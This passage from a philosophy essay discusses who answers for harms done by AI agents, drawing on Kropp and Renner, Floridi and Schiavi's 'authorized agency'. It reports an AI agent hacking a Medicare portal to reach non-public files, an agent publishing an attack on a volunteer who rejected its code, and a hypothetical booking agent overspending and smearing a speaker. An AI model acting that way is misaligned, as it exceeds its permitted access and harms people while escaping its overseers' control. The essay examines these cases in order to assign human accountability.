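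One reply is that distributing responsibility can mean assigning more duties rather than dividing a fixed amount into smaller shares, as long as each duty belongs to someone in particular. In an operating theatre, a nurse counts the swabs and the surgeon checks the wound before closing it. The nurse's duty doesn't reduce the surgeon's. If a swab is left inside the patient, the nurse has to answer fully for the count and the surgeon for the check.

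Kropp and Renner give seven guidelines that could serve as a starting point, but they mostly don't say who should follow them. The right-hand column of the table lists a suggested person or group for each.

| Guideline | What it asks for | A duty that someone could have |
|---|---|---|
| Revisability | Designers keep the system explainable and open to change, so that old specifications don't dictate future therapy | The manufacturer documents the thresholds and lets therapists change them |
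| Social responsiveness | People watch how a local solution spreads, for example from a wristband to a collar for anyone who deviates from a norm | The health authority approves each new use separately |
| Internal and external coherence | People check what happens when the setting changes, as when data move from research servers to a commercial cloud | The clinic asks families again before it moves their data |
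| Multicausality | Developers keep testing their models, since skin and heart readings can contradict each other | The manufacturer tests the device on children, for whom there are few comparison data |
| Unintended consequences | Users stay able to manage without the device, as pilots practise landing without autopilot | The therapist regularly assesses Noah's progress without the sensor data |
| Precaution | People from several disciplines map how errors could spread, and match control with accountability | The clinic names a person to act when readings look wrong |
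| Human-centred design | People examine which kinds of agency the arrangement supports or restricts | The therapist asks Noah whether he still wants to wear it |

With such a list, his parents would know whom to call. But somebody has to draw it up, and Kropp and Renner say they offer no definitive answer about how to organise responsibility. They also warn against fixing in advance who is responsible for what, because the arrangement changes as people use it. A clinic could therefore revise the list from time to time.

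Their own account suggests that the people who decided to use the wristband should draw it up. In their account, certain actors authorise the use of AI, and none of these actors is an AI system. Those who chose the wristband can reasonably be expected to find out who will do what, and to answer for the omission if they don't. This rescues the network view from the objection, but by returning to particular people.

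These questions arose in practice in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and gained access to non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed the company had disclosed the hack so late, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that OpenAI took months to answer. Emails and text messages then revealed delays by officials in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

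Albanese could complain to Altman without a theory of the agent's responsibility. Much of his complaint was about the delay, and people at OpenAI could have reported the breach sooner whether or not anyone there could have foreseen it. The officials' own delays did not excuse the company's, because each side had its own duty to act on what it knew.

### Could the system answer for itself?

Luciano Floridi, whose view Fritz and colleagues criticise, calls a system a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive and its actions have morally significant effects. He doesn't think such a system is responsible, since responsibility requires intentions, but he calls it accountable, in the sense that people can modify, disconnect or delete it.

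Fritz and colleagues answer that "moral agent" is an empty term once we separate it from responsibility. An avalanche can do terrible harm, but we don't call it a moral agent. We can also repair or switch off a faulty recruitment program without calling it one, and doing so may make it easier to excuse the people who built or used the program. They are less critical of Deborah Johnson, who says that users, designers and machines produce results together but holds only the humans responsible. Their only objection is that calling all of this "agency" is misleading.

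In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (Undark, March 2026), Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, makes a more practical case against treating AI agents as persons. He starts with a case in which Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on a software project, rejected an AI agent's contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an article attacking him. Its owner later told Shambaugh anonymously that the agent had acted with little oversight. Like Timaite and Castelle, Schiavi fears that personhood for such systems would let people escape blame by pointing to the bot. He calls this "responsibility laundering".

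Schiavi's main argument comes from medicine. A doctor who correctly chooses between two bad options may still have something to answer for afterwards, perhaps to a grieving family. An AI agent can produce an apology, but Schiavi argues that it can't bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask for forgiveness. He overstates the point about repair, because an agent that deletes a file may be able to restore it, although it has nothing of its own to give up.

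Schiavi therefore proposes "authorized agency", which has four parts:

- An authority envelope states what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. This is close to Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope.
- A human-of-record, whose name is public, authorises the envelope and remains answerable even if the agent goes beyond it.
- Interrupt authority lets that person pause or disable the agent without having to argue with it or suffer a penalty at work.
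- An answerability chain allows others to trace an action back to whoever authorised it.

A public name would have helped Shambaugh, who knew the agent had an owner but not who the owner was. That is a lack of information, which is easier to fix than the responsibility gap Matthias and Sparrow describe. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares AI systems with older artificial servants such as the Golem, also holds people and institutions morally responsible. This rules out the machine, but we still need something like Schiavi's chain to identify the responsible person.

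The human-of-record also resembles an earlier answer to Sparrow. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a military robot in advance. Sparrow's worry was that this person would be punished for something he could not control. Volunteering makes the punishment less unfair, but it doesn't make him negligent if he was careful. Similarly, we shouldn't imprison someone for his brother's crimes, even if he agreed to it in advance.

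The human-of-record arrangement is easier to defend if we separate answering for an act from being to blame for it. A person can fairly promise to explain what her agent did, apologise, and put things right as far as possible, even when she could not have prevented it. Parents do this for their children. We should blame the person only if she was careless or meant harm. But the arrangement would be unfair if an employer named a junior employee who had no real power to stop the agent. Schiavi rules this out by requiring that the person's authority be real.

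### Who answers for the booking?

Nyholm would probably hold the organiser mainly responsible for the 900-euro booking, since she set the goal and could have stopped the agent. The company would share responsibility if its design made the agent spend too readily. On Köhler's view, the organiser used the agent as an instrument, so her responsibility depends on how carefully she used it. Giving the agent a payment card without a limit on fees looks mildly careless. If the company had wrongly told her that the agent always asks before spending more than 300 euros, the company would have been careless instead.

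Kropp and Renner would look at the whole arrangement, including the bank that might have sent an alert and the speaker who might have asked her to confirm. They would care more about improving it than finding a culprit. By Schiavi's standard, she is the natural human-of-record, although she never wrote a proper envelope. She must answer to the speaker even if the agent went further than she wanted.

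On all of these views, the speaker has someone to turn to. They differ more over the organiser's complaint, since she can blame the company only if it did something wrong, and the agent's booking a decent speaker for a high fee is weak evidence that it did.

Suppose the agent had also tried to discourage cancellations by publishing an attack on the speaker who dropped out, and she lost other work because of it. If nobody had known an agent to do such a thing before, perhaps neither the organiser nor the company would be to blame. The speaker would still deserve a correction, an apology and compensation, which the organiser and the company could provide and the agent could not. But after what happened to Shambaugh, a company that sells such an agent without precautions can no longer say it had no idea this might happen.
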